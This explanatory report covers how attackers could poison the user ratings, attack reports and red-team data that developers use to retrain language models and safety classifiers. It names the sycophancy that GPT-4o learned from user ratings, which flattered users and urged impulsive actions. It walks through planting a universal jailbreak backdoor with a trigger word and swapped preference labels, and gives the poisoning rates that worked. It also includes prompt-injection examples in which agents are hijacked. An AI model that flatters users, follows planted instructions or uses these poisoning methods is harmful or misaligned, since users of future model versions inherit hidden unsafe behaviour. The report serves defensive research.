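# Poisoning of feedback and attack-report channels used to retrain AI models

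## How ratings, attack reports and red-team data end up in training

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, learn in stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant, first by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by training it on people's judgements of which answers are good. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Many developers also run a safety classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones.

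Much of the material for the later stages of training comes from people the developer doesn't employ, or employs only by the task. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that developers can't always verify the integrity of this third-party data. This leaves room for data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the trained model behave as they want. Outsiders' material reaches training by three main routes. A feedback channel carries users' ratings of a model's answers. An attack-report channel carries attacks that somebody reported or an automatic system flagged. Crowdsourced red-team data consists of attack prompts and labels from outsiders whom a developer asked to make its model misbehave.

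### A thumbs-up

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta turned user ratings into training data. The ratings were "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. About one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers sampled a million answers from live traffic, over-representing those with hearts so that they made up 10 percent of the set. They stored each answer with up to ten turns of earlier conversation and a label of 1 if it had received a heart or 0 if it had not. They then used this data to train a reward model, which takes in a conversation and an answer and returns a score, in this case the estimated probability of a heart.

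Each click therefore affects the assistant only indirectly, by slightly changing the score used to train it. Han and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write four answers to each prompt, then trained it on the highest-scoring one. They also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them. Too much weight also produced answers that kept ending with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

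OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to the model GPT-4o added a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

### A reported attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an assistant to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. The user is attacking the model's safety training.

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in content that an AI agent processes for a user, such as an email or a web page. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. In an example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks the agent to summarize unread mail, and a malicious message in the inbox gets the agent to forward tax documents to a stranger.

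A developer that learns of a working prompt injection can train its agent to ignore such instructions. OpenAI does this continuously for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, and has shipped a retrained agent to all Atlas users. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for refusing to comply. Outsiders seem to influence OpenAI's training indirectly. Most of the attacks come from an automated attacker that the company built, and OpenAI describes emulating techniques it observes in the wild, which is different from copying reported text into a training set.

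The developer can also retrain the safety classifier, which brings the outsider's words much closer to the training data. In a scheme called rapid response, a language model writes variants of a newly caught jailbreak, and the developer trains the classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on this scheme.

Public contests supply large numbers of attacks. The organisers of the contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) used participants' first-phase submissions to update some of the defences for the second phase. Another contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena run by the security company Gray Swan, drew 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, according to Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Its organisers give each participating lab the complete attack data on that lab's own models.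 *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives the purpose as "to support robustness research", which doesn't establish that any lab trains on the data. The contest now recurs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. It also lists a public bug bounty that several labs are sponsoring to improve "future models and safeguards".

### A red-teamer's prompt

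Red-teaming means attacking a model on its developer's behalf to find out where it fails. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to hold conversations with an assistant and make it behave badly. At every turn the interface showed two candidate answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a failure and produced a labelled pair. Anthropic trained a reward model on these pairs to give harmful answers low scores, then trained the assistant to score well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which covers the same data collection, mentions one filter, which removed comparisons where the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference.

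Anthropic released 38,961 of the attacks, and a team at Meta reused some of them to train Llama Guard, a safety classifier (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). The team kept the first human message of each conversation, discarded the rest, generated new answers with a Llama model, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label the prompts and answers from scratch. It trained the classifier on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 examples. A sentence that a crowdworker typed for Anthropic could therefore reach a reward model, an assistant and another company's classifier, though only Anthropic used the worker's own label.

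### How a preference changes a model

Training a classifier on such material is simple: the model sees a text and learns to output the word "safe" or "unsafe". Preference data takes more explaining. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it begins with a reward model that assigns a number r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. A formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry converts the gap between two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

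P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

For example, a reward model might score two answers to a dangerous request, giving 1 to answer A, which refuses, and −1 to answer B, which complies. These scores imply an 88.1 percent probability that a person prefers A. Training on a label moves each score by the step size, here 0.1, times the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. If an honest annotator picks A, that probability is 0.119, so A's score rises to 1.012 and B's falls to −1.012. If a poisoner picks B, it is 0.881, so A's score falls to 0.912 and B's rises to −0.912. The false label moves the scores more than seven times as far as the true one and lowers the predicted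 probability that a person prefers A to 86.1 percent.

This is reasonable, because a model has most to learn from examples it gets wrong. Enough honest judgments of the same pair will also outweigh false labels. If 5 percent of the verdicts favour B, the gap settles at log(95/5), or about 2.9, so the refusal still scores clearly higher. The example simplifies by treating the two scores as independent numbers. In a real reward model they come from shared weights, so training on one pair also changes the scores for similar prompts.

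Next the assistant trains against the reward model. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and answers, is

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the assistant and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's answers have drifted from that starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the assistant from over-optimising the reward model. A perfect optimiser would end up with

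π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β )

A poisoner can have a large effect with a small change in reward. The false label above shrank the reward gap by 0.176, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of complying, relative to refusing, by almost six. Refusal is still much more likely in this case, and reversing the order would take many such labels. A corrupted reward model also doesn't necessarily corrupt the assistant, because an answer that the starting model almost never writes starts with a tiny probability, and PPO can reinforce only answers that the assistant produces during training.

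Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They rearranged the last formula so that the assistant's own probabilities imply a reward, and put that into the Bradley–Terry loss. The result is DPO:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) )

Each pair now affects the assistant directly, so a poisoner has one fewer stage to get through. The effect is again largest where the label contradicts the model.

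DPO still needs pairs, and a thumbs-up isn't a pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single verdicts, which they describe as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. Write r for log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) and z₀ for a baseline, an estimate of the overall drift. With good and bad ratings weighted equally, the loss is

1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) for an answer rated good, and 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) for an answer rated bad

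This curve flattens at both ends. When β(r − z₀) has reached −4 for an answer that someone rated good, the rating's effect on training is about fourteen times weaker than it would be at zero, whereas a DPO pair that far out of order would have nearly its full effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as protection against mislabelled data, but it is partial at best. Every example starts near zero, because the assistant starts as a copy of π_ref, so the flattening protects against a false rating only once other data has pushed the assistant the opposite way. It gives no such protection on a subject that nobody else rates.

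### Poisoning, honest noise and run-time attacks

Attackers can use feedback to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or topic the attacker chose. The attacker adds the trigger to some training prompts and labels only those prompts to favour the behaviour. Honest annotators would outvote false labels on ordinary prompts, but their own prompts hardly ever contain the trigger, so the attacker supplies nearly all the labels on prompts that do. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so tests that don't include the trigger won't detect the backdoor. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the most ambitious version, in which the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests of any kind.

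Wrong or disputed labels are common even without an attacker. OpenAI's trained labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. Such disagreements vary in direction and largely average out, whereas a poisoner's labels all push the model the same way. Rando and Tramèr hypothesize that RLHF's tolerance for noisy labels also makes it harder to poison.

Honest feedback can also bias a model. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI initially assessed that a new reward signal based on user ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because users rarely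 respond to a refusal with a heart. Neither case involved an attack, so a model getting worse after learning from its users is not by itself evidence of poisoning.

Poisoning also differs from the attacks that fill the report channels. It changes the model's weights, so it reaches everyone who uses the next version, whereas a jailbreak or prompt injection works at run time on the current conversation or task and leaves the weights unchanged. A run-time attack can still lead to poisoning, because some models that read untrusted text also write training data, a weakness that Huang and colleagues exploit.

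### Four attackers

What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on which parts of a training example they control, and this varies considerably between experiments.

An ordinary user controls the prompt and the rating. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) limits its attacker to these two controls. The model always writes the answer, so the attacker has to get it to produce the unwanted answer before approving it. Other users' data also dilutes any one user's influence. For InstructGPT, OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID, or about 0.6 percent of the 31,000 prompts in its PPO dataset. Someone with several accounts could supply more.

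In Huang and colleagues' set-up, a reporter controls only the text of an attack. The reporter can't change the harmless examples, and the system labels any examples derived from a report as unsafe. The text must also remain a working attack, or the pipeline won't pick it up. The reporter therefore appears to have little influence, since it's far from obvious how adding more "unsafe" examples could make a classifier more lenient.

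The same annotator or red-teamer writes the prompt and judges the answers, a practice Rando and Tramèr suggest changing. Like users, these workers don't write the answers, but in Rando and Tramèr's scenario they choose between two answers from a model without safety training, which makes harmful text much easier to obtain. A single worker can also have a lot of influence on the data. In Ganguli and colleagues' dataset, about 50 people produced some 80 percent of the attacks, an average of 1.6 percent of the dataset each.

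An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, controls the prompt, the answer and the label. Hillel and colleagues test this case as an upper bound on what preference training can be made to teach. Results obtained with this much control are weak evidence of what an outsider can do with a thumbs-up button.

### Why attack data is hard to screen

Filtering out malicious content, the obvious defence, would remove an entire attack dataset. Rando and Tramèr argue that a search for harmful prompts or answers can't expose a poisoner, because red-team prompts are included so that the model learns to handle them. Odd wording is also a poor clue, since Ganguli and colleagues told their workers to be creative and to avoid obvious profanity.

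Checking the labels is more promising. A careful reviewer should notice a harmful answer that someone has marked as the harmless one, and Meta had an expert team relabel every example for Llama Guard. That team labelled only about 14,000 items, however, far fewer than the million answers on which Meta trained its reward model for hearts. Relabelling also does little about a hostile report, because the reported text really is an attack and is correctly labelled "unsafe".

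Ratings may have no correct label to check against, because a heart reaction shows only that somebody liked an answer. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to filter out the reactions that led their reward model to penalise refusals. The improvement was marginal, so they kept the adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

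## What developers and rule makers have written about these channels

Privacy policies and help pages set out which user material a company may train on. They are weaker evidence of what it does train on, because a company that "may use" material doesn't have to. Meta and OpenAI have separately reported training on users' ratings. For Anthropic and Google, the evidence is mainly that their terms allow it.

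### Ratings from people who opted out

OpenAI trains on conversations with ChatGPT and on tasks in Codex, its coding agent, unless the user opts out. Even then, if the user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to the rating, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. One way to opt in is to give feedback in the Playground, a page where developers try out models. OpenAI says a thumbs-down there lets the user share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

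Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user opted in. On September 25, 2025, it switched to training on them unless the user opts out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Ratings are again an exception. According to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, Anthropic "will use" material that a user has explicitly reported, for example through its feedback mechanisms, even after the user opts out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. Anthropic has a similar provision for its business products.

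If users of Google's Gemini assistant turn off the Keep Activity setting, Google doesn't train its models on their future chats unless they submit feedback, such as a rating. When they submit feedback, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows it to collect the last 24 hours of their chats, along with uploaded files and data from connected apps.

By contrast, Microsoft has moved away from training foundation models on data from consumer users of its Copilot assistant. In August 2024, it announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it would soon train on this data, and gave learning from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example. In the older version of the Copilot app, Microsoft trains on conversations unless the user has opted out or belongs to an excluded group, such as people under 18. For the version available since August 18, 2026, Microsoft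 states that it doesn't train foundation models on conversations or feedback. This promise doesn't cover the classifiers that screen Copilot prompts, which Microsoft (2026) describes in its transparency note, so the company could still train those on feedback.

PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people who use Meta's platforms in the ways it trains on can't opt out of AI training, although European users can, according to Fortune (2025). Naidu (2025) found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Meta's December 2025 privacy policy covers prompts, responses and feedback, and allows Meta to use them to develop its AI. Meta says it continuously adds people's interactions to its training datasets, with labels that may include human ratings.

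Opt-outs exist for privacy and do very little against poisoning, because an attacker will leave training switched on. If anything, they help the attacker slightly, since every honest user who opts out removes data that would have diluted the false ratings. The exception for ratings matters more, because a click can submit a whole conversation, much of which the user wrote. The policies don't specify whether a developer will use that conversation only as context for the rating, as Meta did with its heart reactions, or train a model to imitate parts of it.

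Some of that text may come from people who have never used the assistant. Google collects 24 hours of chats with a rating, and these could include an email that Gemini read for the user. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the chat, but it may train on data from Claude for Chrome, which works inside the user's browser. Someone might therefore get text into a training set by planting it in an email or on a web page, though filtering could remove it first.

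### What the companies disclose about checking

Google discloses the most human involvement. Specially trained teams review feedback and the chats attached to it, partly to identify problems that users raise. Separately, reviewers assess whether a sample of Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. When a reviewer writes a better answer, the training signal comes from a trusted person rather than directly from the user. But reviewers may not notice a coordinated campaign, because each rating may look reasonable on its own.

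The other disclosures are mostly about privacy. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Meta says it removes duplicates and low-quality content and applies privacy and safety safeguards. Removing duplicates would catch an attacker who submits the same conversation hundreds of times, but not one who uses a language model to reword it each time.

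Privacy measures can also interfere with security. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before service providers review them. But a company can only limit how much each person contributes, as OpenAI did when it accepted up to 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT, if it knows which records came from the same person. It can protect privacy and still enforce a limit by applying the limit before removing the ID, or by replacing the ID with a random code. Neither Anthropic nor Google specifies such a step in these pages.

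### Assistants that learn from what users do

Few people rate a chatbot's answers, but programmers give coding assistants much richer feedback when they accept, edit or discard suggested code.

On April 24, 2026, GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, began training on data from individual users of its assistant, GitHub Copilot. The data includes suggestions that the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can opt out, and the opt-out covers ratings too, unlike at OpenAI, where a rating overrides it. Training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised the rate at which programmers accepted suggestions in several languages, and GitHub gives this improvement as a reason for including the public. However, Microsoft can identify and discipline its employees, whereas almost anybody can open a free GitHub account.

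Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains much faster. In March 2026 it described a system that produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. Software on the user's machine records how the user responds to the current checkpoint. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts them into rewards for training the model, and releases the result to users, whose reactions feed the next round. The company prefers real users to simulated ones because simulations are always somewhat wrong.

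The speed is needed because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own latest outputs rather than an older version's. Each training step therefore needs new user reactions to the latest checkpoint. Cursor reported that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, its model that suggests edits as a programmer types. A version of Tab trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

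A cycle of a few hours leaves little time to inspect the data before it changes a model that people are using. It also lets an attacker find out within a day whether an attempt worked, and adjust. But honest users can correct the model just as quickly. If a poisoned update made Composer worse at ordinary work, programmers would reject more of its code, and later updates would push the model back toward better code. This wouldn't remove a backdoor, because programmers would hardly ever type its trigger.

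### Who supplies the attacks

For attack data, the developers' own systems and invited experts play a larger role. OpenAI trained the automated attacker behind its Atlas browser agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompt injections that succeed. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the target agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and repeats the test several times. OpenAI hides this reasoning from outside users, which gives its attacker an advantage over outside attackers. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

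When OpenAI retrains the agent, it prioritizes the attacks that currently work. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in external reports.

Reports from invited testers have directly affected OpenAI's classifiers. From May to August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards on biological weapons for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that work across many harmful requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that this work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes and others to focused training of the classifiers. OpenAI also used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and measure the improvement. The institute had access that ordinary reporters do not get, including prototypes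 of the safeguards, models with some protections removed and the reasoning of the internal monitors.

These reports came from a known institution with a reputation to protect, and the two teams met about once a week. This is strong vetting, but it depends more on trusting the sender than on examining the data, and it would be hard to extend to thousands of anonymous reporters.

Some attack reports lead to software repairs instead of retraining, and these give a poisoner no way into a training set. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an agent hijacking attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

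Anthropic accepts attack data from ordinary users. It may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which works on detecting misuse, even if the users have opted out of training. An attacker should be able to get a conversation flagged easily by making a sufficiently alarming request. They would still have to influence what the model learns from it, which depends on how Anthropic labels and selects the flagged material.

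In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, a stricter tier of safeguards aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said that automated monitoring and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, help it discover new attacks. One of its remedies is to generate synthetic jailbreaks that resemble a discovered one and train a new classifier on them. This is close to the rapid-response scheme that Huang and colleagues attack. An outsider's influence on the new classifier depends on how much of the original jailbreak survives in the synthetic ones.

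Google says it uses Gemini data to protect the public, for example by updating safety classifiers and model filters, and that feedback helps it detect unsafe requests. Microsoft collected conversations about risks such as jailbreaks from human participants and an automated generator, but describes using them for evaluation. Public contests such as Gray Swan's are the most open to outsiders, but the labs might not train on the attacks they receive, so the contests are weaker evidence than Anthropic's terms that outsiders' input can reach training.

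### The argument for training on attacks

Developers have good reason to retrain on reported attacks, because attackers keep inventing methods that nobody can list in advance. A successful attack shows where the current model fails, and training on it and similar examples should fix that weakness and perhaps some related ones. The attacker then has to find something new, which takes time and money. OpenAI doesn't expect ever to fully solve prompt injection, and aims instead to keep making it more difficult and expensive to exploit. Anthropic makes a related case for using people's chats, saying it expects them to make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

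The argument assumes that whoever wrote the attack wanted it to work on the current model. If so, the attack is good evidence of a weakness, even if its author is malicious. But someone who knows that the developer retrains on reported attacks might write one to influence the next model. Training on such an attack can teach a classifier the wrong lesson even if the attack is real and correctly labelled. For example, the attacker might pair the harmful request with a feature they want the classifier to misread.

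The assumption is safest for attacks that the developer generates itself, although OpenAI's attacker isn't fully isolated because it also imitates outside methods. The assumption is reasonable for a government institute working under an agreement. It has little support for a flagged chat from an unknown account, so the developer has to rely on checking the data.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses this problem, but only for high-risk AI systems. It requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. A separate clause requires developers of systems that keep learning after they reach the market to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased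 outputs influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

The feedback-loop clause seems to be written for unintended drift, such as when a coding assistant learns from accepted suggestions that it wrote itself. ChatGPT's turn to sycophancy in 2025 is another case of the general problem, although the clause wouldn't necessarily have applied to it. Hostile ratings fit better under the data poisoning clause. The paragraph of Article 15 that contains this clause opens by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and a developer could argue that a user who clicks thumbs-up is authorised, because the developer invited the rating. The clause probably covers this user anyway, since it describes the attack and not the person behind it.

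These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which is now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is August 2, 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis of the original proposal, noted that the proposal changed the timing of Articles 9 to 15 but not their content. A general chat assistant isn't high-risk by default, so even after these dates Article 15 won't automatically cover the channels used to retrain ChatGPT or Gemini.

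In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary, and a developer can follow it without publishing anything about its filters. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, updated in March 2025, gives developers a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences. It classifies attackers by their goals, their knowledge and what they control, including the labels. NIST calls it clean-label poisoning when an attacker can insert examples but not choose their labels, which describes the hostile attack reporter well. NIST also recognises that poisoning can occur during RLHF, where developers may gather data from many people. It discusses defences such as cleaning the training data and using training methods that tolerate some corruption, and warns that existing defences have limits.

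California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data under twelve headings. PYMNTS reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic address every heading but identify no specific datasets. They use broad categories such as user-provided data, data from third-party partners and synthetic data. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the law also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. A stand-alone safety classifier might well qualify. Its developer would then not have to disclose its training data under this law, even though it is the model that learns most directly from reported attacks.

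None of these documents shows how well a company filters feedback and attack reports. They omit what share of ratings it discards, whether it looks for coordinated accounts, and whether anyone checks a reported attack for signs that its author wanted it in the training set. A company may do all of this and have good reason not to disclose it, because a published filter is easier to evade. The lack of detail is therefore weak evidence that the checks are missing, but without it outsiders cannot confirm that they work.

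## Experiments in which annotators and red-teamers mislabel preference data

Anthropic's red-team crowdworkers both wrote the harmful prompts and judged the answers, so a dishonest worker could have controlled both the prompt and the label. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr simulated such a worker. Several later experiments reuse their data and basic method, so the results can be compared, at least roughly.

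### A secret word in the red-team data

Rando and Tramèr started with the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's released preference data, about 42,500 comparisons made by crowdworkers. They poisoned comparisons by adding a secret word to the end of the prompt and swapping the labels, so that the more harmful answer became the preferred one. A real saboteur could do this by typing the word and clicking the wrong answer. In the interface described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which asked workers to choose the more harmful answer, the saboteur would click the less harmful one.

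The attacker wants the word to work like an administrator's password that unlocks harmful answers on any subject. For this to happen, the reward model r has to satisfy two inequalities at once. For a prompt p:

r(p, harmless answer) > r(p, harmful answer)

r(p + secret word, harmless answer) < r(p + secret word, harmful answer)

Training on the honest comparisons produces the first inequality and training on the poisoned ones produces the second. The two sets of comparisons hardly interfere with each other because honest workers don't type the word. In the next stage, the reward model's scores should push the assistant to refuse ordinary harmful requests and comply with those that contain the word.

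### What 212 false labels did to the reward model

Rando and Tramèr built reward models from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested each on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once as written and once with the secret word added to every prompt. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the harmless answer received the higher score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

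| Share poisoned | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Whenever the word appeared, 212 false labels were enough to push the reward model's accuracy below the 50 percent expected from guessing. At 5 percent the reversal was almost complete. A model that is right 74 percent of the time would score 26 percent if the word reversed all its choices. Accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a developer who tested only on clean data would see nothing wrong.

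The larger reward model was no more resistant to the attack. Six other secret strings, ranging from a single character to a long invented word, worked about as well. Rando and Tramèr found no consistent advantage in poisoning only the comparisons with the biggest difference in harmfulness, rather than picking at random. A small number of poisoned labels is probably enough because the secret word reliably separates the poisoned comparisons from the unpoisoned ones, so the reward model can fit both sets by learning a single exception.

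### Why the assistant was harder to corrupt

Rando and Tramèr then used PPO to train chat models against the poisoned reward models. They gave each chat model 224 test prompts, with and without the word, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model. They removed the word before scoring, so that the score depended only on the answer.

The backdoor appeared in the assistant when 5 percent of the data was poisoned, and was stronger at 10 percent. The threshold was the same for both model sizes. About 200 false labels were enough to push the reward model's accuracy below chance, but it took about 2,100 to change the assistant.

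One reason is that PPO reinforces only what the assistant itself writes, and an assistant that nearly always refuses rarely writes the harmful answer that would earn the high score. The attacker can't supply that answer at this stage. More poison helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its wrong scores and by putting more triggered prompts into the PPO stage. If the assistant complied with one triggered prompt in a hundred, for example, it would comply about 4 times in one pass through the data at 1 percent poisoning and about 21 times at 5 percent.

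Two changes lowered the threshold to 3 percent. One was to run PPO for a second epoch (a second pass through the data). The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5 percent, even though two passes at 3 percent involve more triggered prompts, about 2,550. Rando and Tramèr infer that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of triggered prompts the assistant is trained on, a question that later scaling experiments address directly. The other change was to poison only conversations about murder. This backdoor worked well on that topic but carried over poorly to others, so the attacker could poison less data but would give up a trigger that works on any topic.

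The researchers also trained models on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone. Even with 10 percent of the data poisoned, the trigger word didn't unlock harmful answers to new prompts. Although RLHF made the backdoor harder to plant, the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning also made it universal. Supervised fine-tuning ties the behaviour to particular examples, whereas in PPO the reward model scores whatever the assistant writes in response to any prompt containing the trigger word.

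Without the trigger word, the poisoned assistants scored as well on safety as before, but in several published samples, the models poisoned at 10 percent answered harmful questions with only an ellipsis. An ellipsis can get a good safety score because it is harmless, but a developer who read the answers would notice the problem immediately. Rando and Tramèr say that RLHF is brittle and that some of their models produced useless text. They released their poisoned models for others to study, and a later competition challenged teams to find backdoors of this kind.

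### What the attacker would need

Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5 percent of the data is probably impractical, but it may be feasible in crowdsourced red-teaming, where a few people write most of the attacks. Three of Anthropic's busiest workers, who averaged 1.6 percent of the attacks each, could together have supplied about 5 percent. One very productive person with several accounts could have done the same. But these attackers would have to put the trigger word in every prompt they wrote, and an unusual word at the end of one prompt in twenty should be easy to find by counting.

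Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. With fresh prompts, the assistant would never encounter the trigger word during PPO, so it couldn't earn a reward for responding to it. They further assume that nobody checks the labels and that the person who writes a prompt also ranks the answers. If an honest second person ranked them, that person would usually mark the harmful answer as harmful, and the attacker's prompt would then train against the backdoor. All of these assumptions match how Anthropic collected and used the data in 2022.

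A simulation on old data can't show how an attacker would adapt. Anthropic retrained its models roughly every week and gave its crowdworkers the new versions. A saboteur could have tried the trigger word on each version and, as soon as it had some effect, used it to get worse answers to approve. Meanwhile, honest workers would have been adding clean comparisons. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their attack might behave differently in a live run, which they couldn't afford to carry out.

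### Whether DPO is easier to poison

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO, which skips the reward model, is more vulnerable to poisoning than PPO. They again added a trigger to the same Anthropic data and swapped the labels, then trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

When they chose the comparisons at random, DPO was no easier to poison than PPO. Both needed about 4 to 5 percent. The difference appeared when they chose the comparisons carefully. They first trained a model on clean data and calculated, for every comparison, how strongly it favoured the preferred answer:

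score = β log( π(preferred | x) / π_ref(preferred | x) ) − β log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) )

They then poisoned the comparisons with the highest scores, where honest training moves the model furthest toward the honest verdict. DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model, so swapping these labels produces especially large updates. If the model has a score of 4 in favour of an answer, a label against that answer gets a weight of 0.98, compared with 0.5 when the model has no preference.

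On Llama 2, this selection let the attack work with about one-eighth as much poisoned data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five epochs, the average rating with the trigger present was 3.42 when Pathmanathan and colleagues had poisoned 0.5 percent of the data by selection, 3.43 when they had poisoned 4 percent at random, and 2.26 when they had poisoned 0.5 percent at random. The advantage was smaller on the other two models, where poisoning 0.5 percent by selection had roughly half the effect of poisoning 4 percent at random, as measured with a clean reward model. Selection needed about 1 percent to match the effect of 4 percent at random.

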